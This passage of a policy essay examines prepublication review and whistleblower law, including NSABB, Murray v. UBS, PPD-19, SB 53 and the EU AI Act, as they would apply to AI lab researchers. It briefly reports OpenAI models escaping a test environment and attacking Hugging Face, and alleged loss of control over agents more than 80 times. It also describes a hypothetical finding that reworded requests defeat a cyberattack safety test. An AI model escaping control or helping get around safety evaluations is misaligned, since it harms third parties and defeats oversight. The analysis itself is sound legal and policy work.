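This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

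NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen new evidence on how H5N1 was evolving in nature, which made the mutations look more useful for surveillance. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had been able to explain that circulating viruses needed very few further changes in hemagglutinin. The majority also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to withhold results that could protect them.

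The six in the minority thought Fouchier's viruses did appear both transmissible and as dangerous as the original strain. They doubted that knowing the mutations would help much in the near future, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time and a natural strain might evolve along a different path.

The disagreement was therefore partly a factual one about how dangerous Fouchier's ferret virus was. More experiments might have settled that question, but experiments on a possible pandemic virus carry their own risks. The rest of the disagreement was about how much weight to give benefits that might arrive late or not at all.

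Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, objected to how the meeting was set up. In an April 2012 letter to US health officials, he complained that they had chosen an agenda and speakers designed to produce the result they got. The board did hear some of the case for restriction from security experts. But the authors were there to defend their papers, and nobody had an equal stake in arguing against them. The board's change of vote doesn't show whether Osterholm was right, because either good new evidence or a one-sided meeting could have produced it.

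A panel that hears a researcher argue for publication could ask someone to prepare the opposing case. It could also let its members call witnesses, so that officials who want a particular outcome do not choose all the speakers.

### Fouchier's export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that his manuscript fell under European rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, so he also needed an export licence before sending it to *Science*. No European government had required this for a scientific paper before. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw the licence as its only available tool.

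Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he was convinced he didn't need one, as he explained in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012, which allowed the paper to appear in *Science*.

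Erasmus Medical Center still wanted a court to rule that scientists didn't need licences to publish, but in September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the ruling meant similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need licences.

In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, a partial victory for Erasmus. According to Arms Control Law, the judges reasoned that the lower court should never have taken up the case because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. They did not decide whether the government had been right to demand one.

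Fouchier had little chance of safely finding out whether he needed a licence. If he published without one, he risked prison. If he applied and got one, the court would say there was nothing left to dispute. He could have contested a refusal, but his paper would have stayed unpublished in the meantime. The next Dutch virologist with a similar paper would face the same uncertainty, and a university lawyer would probably tell her to apply. A lab could avoid this problem by letting staff contest the rule itself, even after it has approved the paper that raised the question.

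### Who has to make the case

The NSABB's starting position was that scientists should be free to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant, near-term danger, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. Anyone who wanted a restriction had to show that the paper posed one of these dangers. By contrast, a former intelligence officer who appeals has to show that her text is not classified, often against a reviewer who knows things she doesn't.

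Intelligence agencies have a good reason to review their staff's writing before publication, because only the agency can see how one fact connects with others. This reason is weaker at an AI lab, where the researcher who made a finding probably knows more about its dangers than the managers who restrict it.

Critics of prepublication review want authors to be free to publish if the agency doesn't respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, has proposed limiting review to three days for texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for those up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. Others have suggested that an agency that misses its deadline should lose its right to object.

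Treating silence as approval would work well for most op-eds, but it would be reckless for a paper like Fouchier's, because a dangerous recipe could be released if the reviewer was overworked or away and didn't respond. But treating silence as refusal rewards officials for doing nothing, as Bolton's case shows. Section 1.8 avoids both problems for staff challenges, because an unanswered challenge can go to ISCAP while the information stays secret.

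Reviewers can release part of a text if they can separate the useful part from the dangerous part. Intelligence reviewers can often cut a name or a date and leave the author's argument intact. The bird flu papers were much harder to divide, but the AI researcher's paper should be easier than those were.

Other labs might still want her reworded requests so they can check her result. If her lab has no secure system for sharing them, it will have to choose, as the NSABB did, between withholding evidence from people who could use it and publishing it for everyone. The board's majority and minority agreed that the need for such a system was critical.

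Reviewers also need different skills depending on what they have to decide. An intelligence reviewer mostly asks whether something is classified, which the court in *Edgar* described as a yes-or-no question. She doesn't have to weigh the book's value, since even a brilliant public argument gives her no reason to approve a secret. The NSABB had no list of secrets to consult, so its members had to estimate what attackers and health officials could each do with the mutations. After two days with the authors and outside experts, a third of the members still disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper. Like the NSABB, reviewers at AI labs usually have to estimate what an attacker could do with a finding.

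## How protection from retaliation works

A researcher may win her case before a review panel and still be dismissed for going to it. US law forbids retaliation for only some kinds of report. The laws that cover finance, nuclear power, aviation and railroads use much the same test. The employee must show that she did something the law protects, that her employer then took action against her, that someone behind that decision knew what she had done, and that what she did helped cause the decision. The employer can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. If it can't, she can get her job back with lost pay.

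### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on this test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for customers of UBS, a bank, and had to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressuring him to support their business strategies. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

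Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of securities rules. The Act forbids the company to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against them for reporting. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

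The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Murray had to prove only that his complaints were a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. A company that treats an employee worse because of a protected report breaks the law even if nobody there bears him ill will. This would matter at an AI lab, where a manager might sincerely see a researcher as a security risk because she keeps asking to publish.

Courts still disagree about how much a factor must contribute. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out a $903,300 verdict for the second time because the trial judge had told the jury that Murray's complaints counted if they "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court held that the complaints must have helped cause the dismissal. For example, if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower, the whistleblowing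 has affected how the dismissal happens without being a reason for it.

Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), lists eight other appeals courts that had adopted the looser definition. The Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). An employee's chances may therefore depend on where she sues. Several of the largest AI labs are based in California, where the appeals court has used the looser definition in a railroad case. Murray still had no final judgment almost 14 years after losing his job.

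Murray's jurors also asked whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had contributed to it. The judge told them to consider anyone who knew of Murray's complaints and influenced the decision because of them. On that approach, a company can't escape liability by having an executive who didn't know about the complaints sign the dismissal letter.

### What the employer has to prove

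The employee has to show that her account is more likely true than not. The employer can defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway, but it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, though lower than the one for a criminal conviction. If jurors think it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the company loses. The U.S. Supreme Court has described the test as whether the company would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had not engaged in the protected activity.

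Employers can meet this standard. Curtis Rookaird, a train conductor, said the railroad BNSF fired him for testing the air brakes on railcars. The trial judge found that the brake test contributed to the firing, but that BNSF would have fired him even without it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the judgment for BNSF (Graber, 2025).

### A dismissal for mishandling information

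Suppose a law protected challenges at AI labs the way the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of fraud. The researcher whose reworded requests raised the model's score from 2% to 30% files a challenge on May 4. On May 20 the lab dismisses her for sending the restricted draft, including the requests, to her personal email account. She admits sending it and says she wanted to work on it over the weekend. Mishandling information was also the stated reason for OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026.

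She can prove the first three points with the lab's own records, which show that she filed a challenge, that the manager who recommended her dismissal received a copy, and that she lost her job. To show that the challenge contributed to her dismissal, she can point to the 16 days between the two, a good review in March, and a message in which the manager complained about the challenge. She doesn't have to show that he disliked her, or that the email was an invented excuse.

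The lab must then prove that it would have dismissed anyone for that email. The rule and the email log show only that she broke the rule, so the lab's treatment of other people is more important evidence. Suppose six colleagues had sent restricted drafts home in the previous two years. If the lab dismissed all six, it will probably win, even if the manager was glad to see her go. If it warned five and dismissed only the one who had also passed the draft to a competitor, it will probably lose.

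The lab might answer that none of those six drafts contained instructions useful to attackers. This is a fair distinction, but the lab has to prove it, which may mean showing the drafts to a court. How the lab found her email also matters. An automatic system that flags every such message would have flagged hers whether or not she had filed a challenge. If the manager ordered a search of her account on May 5, the lab will find it much harder to argue that the challenge made no difference.

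Under the actual Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she would probably fail at the first step, because arguing that managers have overrated a danger is not reporting fraud. She would have a better case if the lab were publicly traded and she had told her supervisor that the 2% figure was deceiving shareholders.

### Losing a security clearance

Many government and defense jobs require a security clearance, so an agency can end someone's career by revoking it. The employer can then say it dismissed them for lacking a clearance and not for anything they reported.

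Courts rarely question that explanation. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to a civilian employee and removed him from a job that required one. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial without clear permission from Congress. Clearances depend on predictions about who might compromise secrets, and the Court thought the agencies responsible for security should make those predictions.

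Later courts have applied *Egan* to decisions that fall short of a formal denial. The CIA stopped processing Nathan Mowery for a post after a psychological evaluation. The agency said this was not a clearance denial, but in 2022 the Fourth Circuit dismissed his discrimination and retaliation claims because the evaluation had assessed whether he could protect secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Disability Discrimination/Retaliation (7th Cir.)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected a claim that officials had delayed a clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints. An official may be able to punish someone as effectively by leaving her clearance application unanswered as by revoking her clearance.

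The lawyer Mark Zaid has so far done better. In 2019 he represented the intelligence whistleblower who complained about President Trump's dealings with the president of Ukraine. Trump later revoked Zaid's clearance. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that Zaid needed access to classified material to advise his clients competently. It blocked the revocation and found that he would probably succeed in several claims, including retaliation for his speech and violation of his clients' right to counsel, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*.

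The government argues that courts have no power over such decisions. In related appeals in May 2026, its lawyer said courts could not review a revocation even if the president revoked the clearance because of someone's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. If the appeals court accepts this argument, whistleblowers in secret work could lose their lawyers as well as their own clearances.

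*Egan* protects the government's judgments about security. An AI lab's decision to stop a researcher from seeing its unpublished results is an ordinary employment decision, which a court can review as it would a demotion. The lab would have a stronger defense if her job required a federal clearance and the government had withdrawn it.

### PPD-19 and the external review panel

Courts offer little help, so the main protection for intelligence staff comes from inside the government. Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Obama issued in 2012, forbids agencies to use personnel decisions or security clearances to retaliate against staff for protected disclosures. Congress put similar bans into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

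Someone who suffers reprisal first complains within her own agency, normally to its inspector general. If she loses, she can ask the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC OIG) for an external review panel of three inspectors general. She has no automatic right to a panel, but the office may convene one in appropriate cases to decide whether the agency made a clear error, according to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Unlike ISCAP, which hears classification appeals, the panel can only recommend a remedy, and the head of her agency decides whether to accept it.

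The external review is also slow. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under review. If it kept closing three every six months, those 28 would take

28 ÷ 3 × 6 = 56 months,

or more than four and a half years, even if nobody else applied. One panel was still waiting for its members.

The inspector general may also struggle to get evidence. The law gives the office direct access to agencies' information, but the office lacks the technical systems to use it. It often has to request information from units that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them. The office says this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction".

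Staff may doubt that the inspector general's office is independent. In a letter, Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents whistleblowers, wrote that a client had filed a one-page complaint in April 2025 and deliberately left out the most tightly held information, not knowing who would read it. In May the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, placed an adviser in the office. According to a Washington Post story quoted in the letter, he still reported to her. The letter gives one side of the dispute, and the adviser may never have handled the complaint, but a cautious employee would have good reason to say as little as the client did.

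### Whether a classification challenge is protected

Challenging a classification under section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526 probably does not count as a protected disclosure under the reprisal laws. Those laws cover reports of wrongdoing, and a Defense Department analyst who asks why a paragraph about radio software is Secret has not reported any. She would have stronger protection if she told an authorized recipient, such as the inspector general, that an official classified the paragraph to hide a crime. She may therefore be safer accusing an official of a crime than questioning the classification, which is the wrong incentive for a procedure meant to resolve honest disagreements.

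The order has its own ban on retribution, but enforcement is weak. Agencies must apply the ban themselves. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can consider complaints about how agencies carry out the order, and officials who break its rules can face discipline. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

An agency's own regulations may protect a challenger more firmly. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted to dismiss because of their past work on diversity programs. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the court required the agencies to follow their own rules, which gave the officers a chance to seek reassignment and to appeal. A challenger might use the same argument if her agency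 had written its promise of no retribution into a binding regulation. But the case concerned layoffs, so this use of the argument is untested.

The inspector general's latest figures include one similar dispute about secrecy. An employee told senior officials that information collected by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, contained classified material. The employee then alleged two acts of reprisal, which the inspector general investigated but did not substantiate. The employee was warning that information was too exposed, so people who want tighter restrictions may also need protection.

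### How often claims succeed

The IC OIG closed six reprisal investigations in the six months to March 2026. It partly substantiated one complaint, from an employee who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions, and rejected the other five. Four of the six investigations have case numbers from 2023, which suggests they took two years or more.

Six cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if half of all such claims were justified and investigators never made mistakes, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing one success or none in six:

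(1 + 6) ÷ 2^6 = 7 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.11.

There are more data on private employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles claims under the financial and nuclear laws and has published their outcomes through fiscal year 2023. The table totals six years of these outcomes.

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Financial (Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | Nuclear (Energy Reorganization Act) |
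|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 9 (1.1%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Settled | 156 (19.4%) | 43 (27.0%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58.0%) | 91 (57.2%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10.3%) | 17 (10.7%) |
| Moved to federal court | 89 (11.1%) | 6 (3.8%) |
| Total | 803 | 159 |

OSHA rules for the employee in only about 1% of claims, but more may be justified, because employers have most reason to settle the claims they expect to lose. If 20 of 100 claims are justified and employers settle 19 of those, OSHA will find merit in only one. Employers also settle weak claims to avoid legal costs, so the settlement rate isn't a reliable measure of retaliation either. OSHA's merit findings also exclude the outcomes of the 89 financial cases that moved to federal court, where a jury might award hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Murray's did.

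Dismissals are hard to interpret too, because OSHA may have investigated badly. The Labor Department's inspector general audited whistleblower cases, including financial ones, from the year to October 2009. About 80% of the investigations lacked at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. Only 2% of the cases ended in a finding of merit. PEER, a group that supports public employees, notes that another 21% were settled, and that the employee did not get the job back in the vast majority of settlements. OSHA may have improved since then, but the merit rate has stayed about as low.

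The figures do support a narrower conclusion. If an employer retaliates against someone for filing a challenge, she is unlikely to get an official ruling in her favor, and her best realistic outcome is probably a settlement. The figures don't include people who never complained because they expected such an outcome.

### Protection before a lawsuit

A retaliation case can take years, so some laws offer the employee help before it is finally decided. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, OSHA investigates only if she first makes a basic case that her report contributed to the employer's action against her (OSHA, 2015). The employer can then stop the investigation with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the investigation continues and OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which can require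 the employer to take her back.

The employer has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, its objection does not suspend reinstatement, so the employee can return to work while the case continues. This protection is valuable in principle, but OSHA found merit in only 11 of the 962 financial and nuclear cases in the table. Employers may also refuse to comply. The Department of Labor (2023) had to argue in a court brief that judges could enforce a reinstatement order before the case ended.

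An AI lab that had dismissed someone for mishandling secrets would object strongly to restoring her access. OSHA has a compromise for difficult cases, in which the employer pays the employee's salary and benefits but she doesn't return to work. That would protect her income and the lab's information, but it wouldn't help her continue her research.

Keeping a complainant's name from her managers could prevent retaliation. Inspectors general usually may not reveal who complained without that person's consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable. Few people also withhold their names from the inspector general. The IC OIG listed 11 of the 318 complaints it received in the half-year to March 2026, or about 3%, as anonymous.

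Anonymity does little to protect someone whose paper was blocked, because managers will suspect that person first. It works better for someone who wants a paper stopped, because dozens of colleagues may have read the draft. Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, since the employee has to prove that someone behind the alleged retaliation knew or suspected that she had filed the complaint. A dated record of her identity, held by someone outside management, would at least prove that she had filed it.

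Another safeguard is to have an independent reviewer approve any serious discipline against a person with an open challenge. In the invented case, the reviewer could ask before the dismissal how the lab had treated the six other people who sent drafts home. Intelligence agencies have a weaker version. They must notify the inspector general within seven business days of opening a preliminary inquiry into a suspected unauthorized disclosure, and later supply case reports for independent review. The inspector general can notice if an agency opens a leak inquiry into someone who has just complained, but the agency doesn't need approval to open one. The inspector general's office says there is significant room to improve how agencies follow these rules.

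### When the employee really did leak

Employers worry that such laws will protect people who deserve to be dismissed. UBS and its supporters told the U.S. Supreme Court that without a requirement to prove retaliatory intent, innocent companies would be liable for legitimate decisions. The Court answered that employers already have a defense, because a company is not liable if it would have dismissed the person anyway. It admitted that the test favors employees more than some alternatives, but said Congress had chosen it deliberately.

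This answer is convincing when a company applies its rules consistently. If an AI lab dismisses everyone who sends attack instructions to a journalist, it can dismiss a researcher who does so the day after she files a challenge. It will have more trouble justifying a dismissal if it usually ignores small breaches but enforces the rule strictly against someone who has complained, which is the pattern a retaliation law ought to catch.

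Besides leaks to the press, the intelligence reprisal laws exclude complaints that someone knows are false or makes with willful disregard for whether they are true, according to ODNI's *ICIG Features*. An employee who makes an honest mistake is still protected.

An employee who expects to be dismissed for a real breach could file a challenge first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. The lab's best defense is a dated record showing that it had discovered the breach and begun disciplinary action before she filed. Without one, a lab that acted honestly may find it hard to prove that it dismissed her for the breach.

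## What the law gives staff at AI labs

Laws on financial fraud would do little for the researcher in the invented case, but lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI companies. A California law, SB 53, has protected some lab staff since January 2026. In August the European Union extended its whistleblower law to breaches of its AI Act, and a bill is before the U.S. Congress. All three cover people who report a danger or a breach of the law, mostly to an authority. None lets staff demand a review of a restriction, and only the EU law can protect someone who goes public.

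| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of serious AI incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Any employee | Any breach of the law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 |
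| EU, Directive 2019/1937 | Staff, former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, authorities, and in narrow cases the public | Set by each country's law |
| US federal bill, not in force | Current and former employees, and probably contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, managers | The job back, with double back pay |

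### Who counts under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the training threshold, and only OpenAI the revenue threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Labs have released far more capable models since then, so the law probably covers more labs now.

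The strongest protection is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model theft that causes harm and a loss of control that injures someone. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The researcher would probably count because she tests how a model responds to requests for help with cyberattacks, but she can't be sure before she reports.

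Contractors and external evaluators don't count as employees, although labs often rely on them for safety testing. A contractor who has worked full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

A lab might also argue that a safety researcher who reports a danger is only doing her job and so isn't protected. A federal court in California rejected a similar argument from Pfizer in a case under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, according to Mondaq's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing*. The court held that an employee whose job was to identify compliance risks could still be protected when he reported them.

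### The catastrophic-risk threshold

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

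The researcher's finding probably fits none of these. The reworded requests in her finding come from a person who wants help with an attack, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the definition as excluding even large attacks if a human directs them. She would have a much stronger claim if the requests had concerned biological weapons.

Her colleague on the security team, who wants the paper stopped, would have at least as much trouble. The danger must come from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model, and publishing a paper isn't obviously any of those.

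The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. A fault likely to kill 400 people across ten separate incidents, 40 in each, would not be a catastrophic risk under the law.

The threshold would also have been a problem for anyone who foresaw OpenAI's worst known security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An employee who had warned of this could have cited the clause on evading control, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Someone who had only noticed a badly secured test would have found that hard to show.

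### Reporting a misleading statement

SB 53 gives the researcher a second route to protection, which does not depend on casualties. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids the larger ones to mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach, whether or not she is a covered employee.

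Suppose the lab's framework promises to test models with reliable methods, and the lab cites the 2% figure as proof that it did. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which probably covers the original announcement. That defense looks much weaker if the lab repeats the figure for its next release after seeing her 30% result. She could then tell the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

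Even if the Attorney General agreed with her, nothing in SB 53 would entitle her to publish the paper.

The law comes closest to regulating restrictions on safety findings in its redaction rules. A developer may redact the safety documents it has to publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Avoiding bad publicity is not a permitted reason, so an employee who thinks her lab cut a passage for that purpose could report the cut as a violation.

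These rules would be a good model for a lab's decisions about research papers, but they apply only to the documents the law requires, and nobody has a right to have a redaction reviewed.

### The internal channel

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

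This ensures that a report reaches people above the researcher's managers, but SB 53 doesn't say who must investigate or set a deadline for a decision. A lab could still be investigating after a year of monthly updates. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a company could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying.

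An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. But to sue for retaliation under SB 53, she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. Someone who properly reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company finds out who she is and dismisses her.

### Remedies, and the first year of enforcement

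SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, and the company must rebut the employee's case with clear and convincing evidence. A judge can award legal fees to an employee who wins. The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the company's action would scare other staff into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary orders may be the most useful part of the law for someone facing years of litigation, as Trevor Murray did against UBS.

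The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of $500 million and negligible for a large lab. The prospect of damages and a public trial is a better deterrent. It deters the responsible manager less, because a California appeals court ruled in September 2026 that supervisors are not personally liable under section 1102.5, according to National Law Review's *California Court of Appeal Finds Managers Not Liable for Whistleblower Retaliation*.

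Two lawsuits from 2026 show little about how SB 53's whistleblower sections work. In one, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company in June, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he lost his job in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*).

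The other suit concerns the Hugging Face attack. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it has cooperated constructively and that every major lab faces the same problem.

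If Bonta is right, OpenAI's staff know things that he has failed to get from the company by subpoena. SB 53 lists his office among those they may tell. The Institute for Law & AI worried that the Attorney General had no clear mandate to act on a danger that broke no specific law. Public nuisance law may provide that mandate if the court accepts Bonta's argument in the suit.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the state's legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized figures on what covered employees have disclosed. These reports should provide the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

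### The European Union

The EU's Directive 2019/1937 protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Before that date, someone who reported a breach of the Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under another area the directive covered, such as product safety or privacy.

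The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, a German article, lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those covered. Companies with at least 50 staff must set up an internal reporting channel. An employer that dismisses or demotes someone after a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. People who hack into systems to gather evidence get no protection. Independent researchers with no contract with the company can report, but they don't automatically get the employment protections.

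A report has to concern a breach of the law, but the breach doesn't have to threaten 50 people. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. The researcher could argue that her lab breached this duty by relying on a test it knew to be unreliable. The lab could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

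She could send her report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous online tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. They can write in any EU language, track the report and answer questions through a secure inbox. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office should tell them what it has done. The office's separate tool for general complaints would be little use to her because it requires identification and excludes the special duties of general-purpose model providers.

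A researcher in San Francisco could probably use the anonymous tool too, because her employer sells its models in Europe. But if the lab then dismissed her, she would have trouble invoking European employment protections in California.

### When European staff may go public

The directive protects a person who goes to the press or publishes information herself in only a few situations. She is protected if she has already reported the breach to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. She is also protected if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or if the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly, for example because it is colluding with the company.

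Suppose a researcher in Paris reports her lab to the AI Office on September 1. If the normal three-month limit applies and nothing has happened by December 1, she may be able to publish and keep her legal protection. In an exceptional case she would have to wait until March 1. She must also reasonably believe that what she discloses is necessary to reveal the breach. That probably covers the two percentages but not the 500 reworded requests, since readers can understand that the test is unreliable without them.

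The directive comes closer than any of the other laws to giving staff a right to publish, but its protection still depends on a breach. If a lab has complied with the AI Act and only suppressed an interesting result, the directive does not protect an employee who publishes it.

Many labs have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety and security chapter gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk, including telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who take information about serious risks to the authorities. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The code adds no procedure for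 contesting a decision not to publish.

### Britain and New York

British law matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who make a disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show, for example, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to even one person's health or safety. The Act also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers who go to the press have to meet much stricter conditions, including that they aren't acting for personal gain and that going public was reasonable in the circumstances.

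New York has a law for advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, but lab staff there can also use the state's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI considers the general law broader than California's because it covers contractors, and covers substantial and specific dangers to public health and safety even if only one person is at risk. A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw in a model may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

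### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Vulnerabilities are lapses that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. Violations include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

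According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let staff report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. Accounts differ on its coverage of contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes them as covered, whereas Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say a later version of the text added them.

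Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the current proposals, chiefly because it would protect staff who report a danger even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect her at all. The bill would protect her as long as she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, where the public never hears of them.

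It would help the researcher in the invented case more than SB 53 does, because it has no exception for attacks that a human directs. But she would be free only to tell the government about her 30% result, and her managers could keep forbidding the paper.

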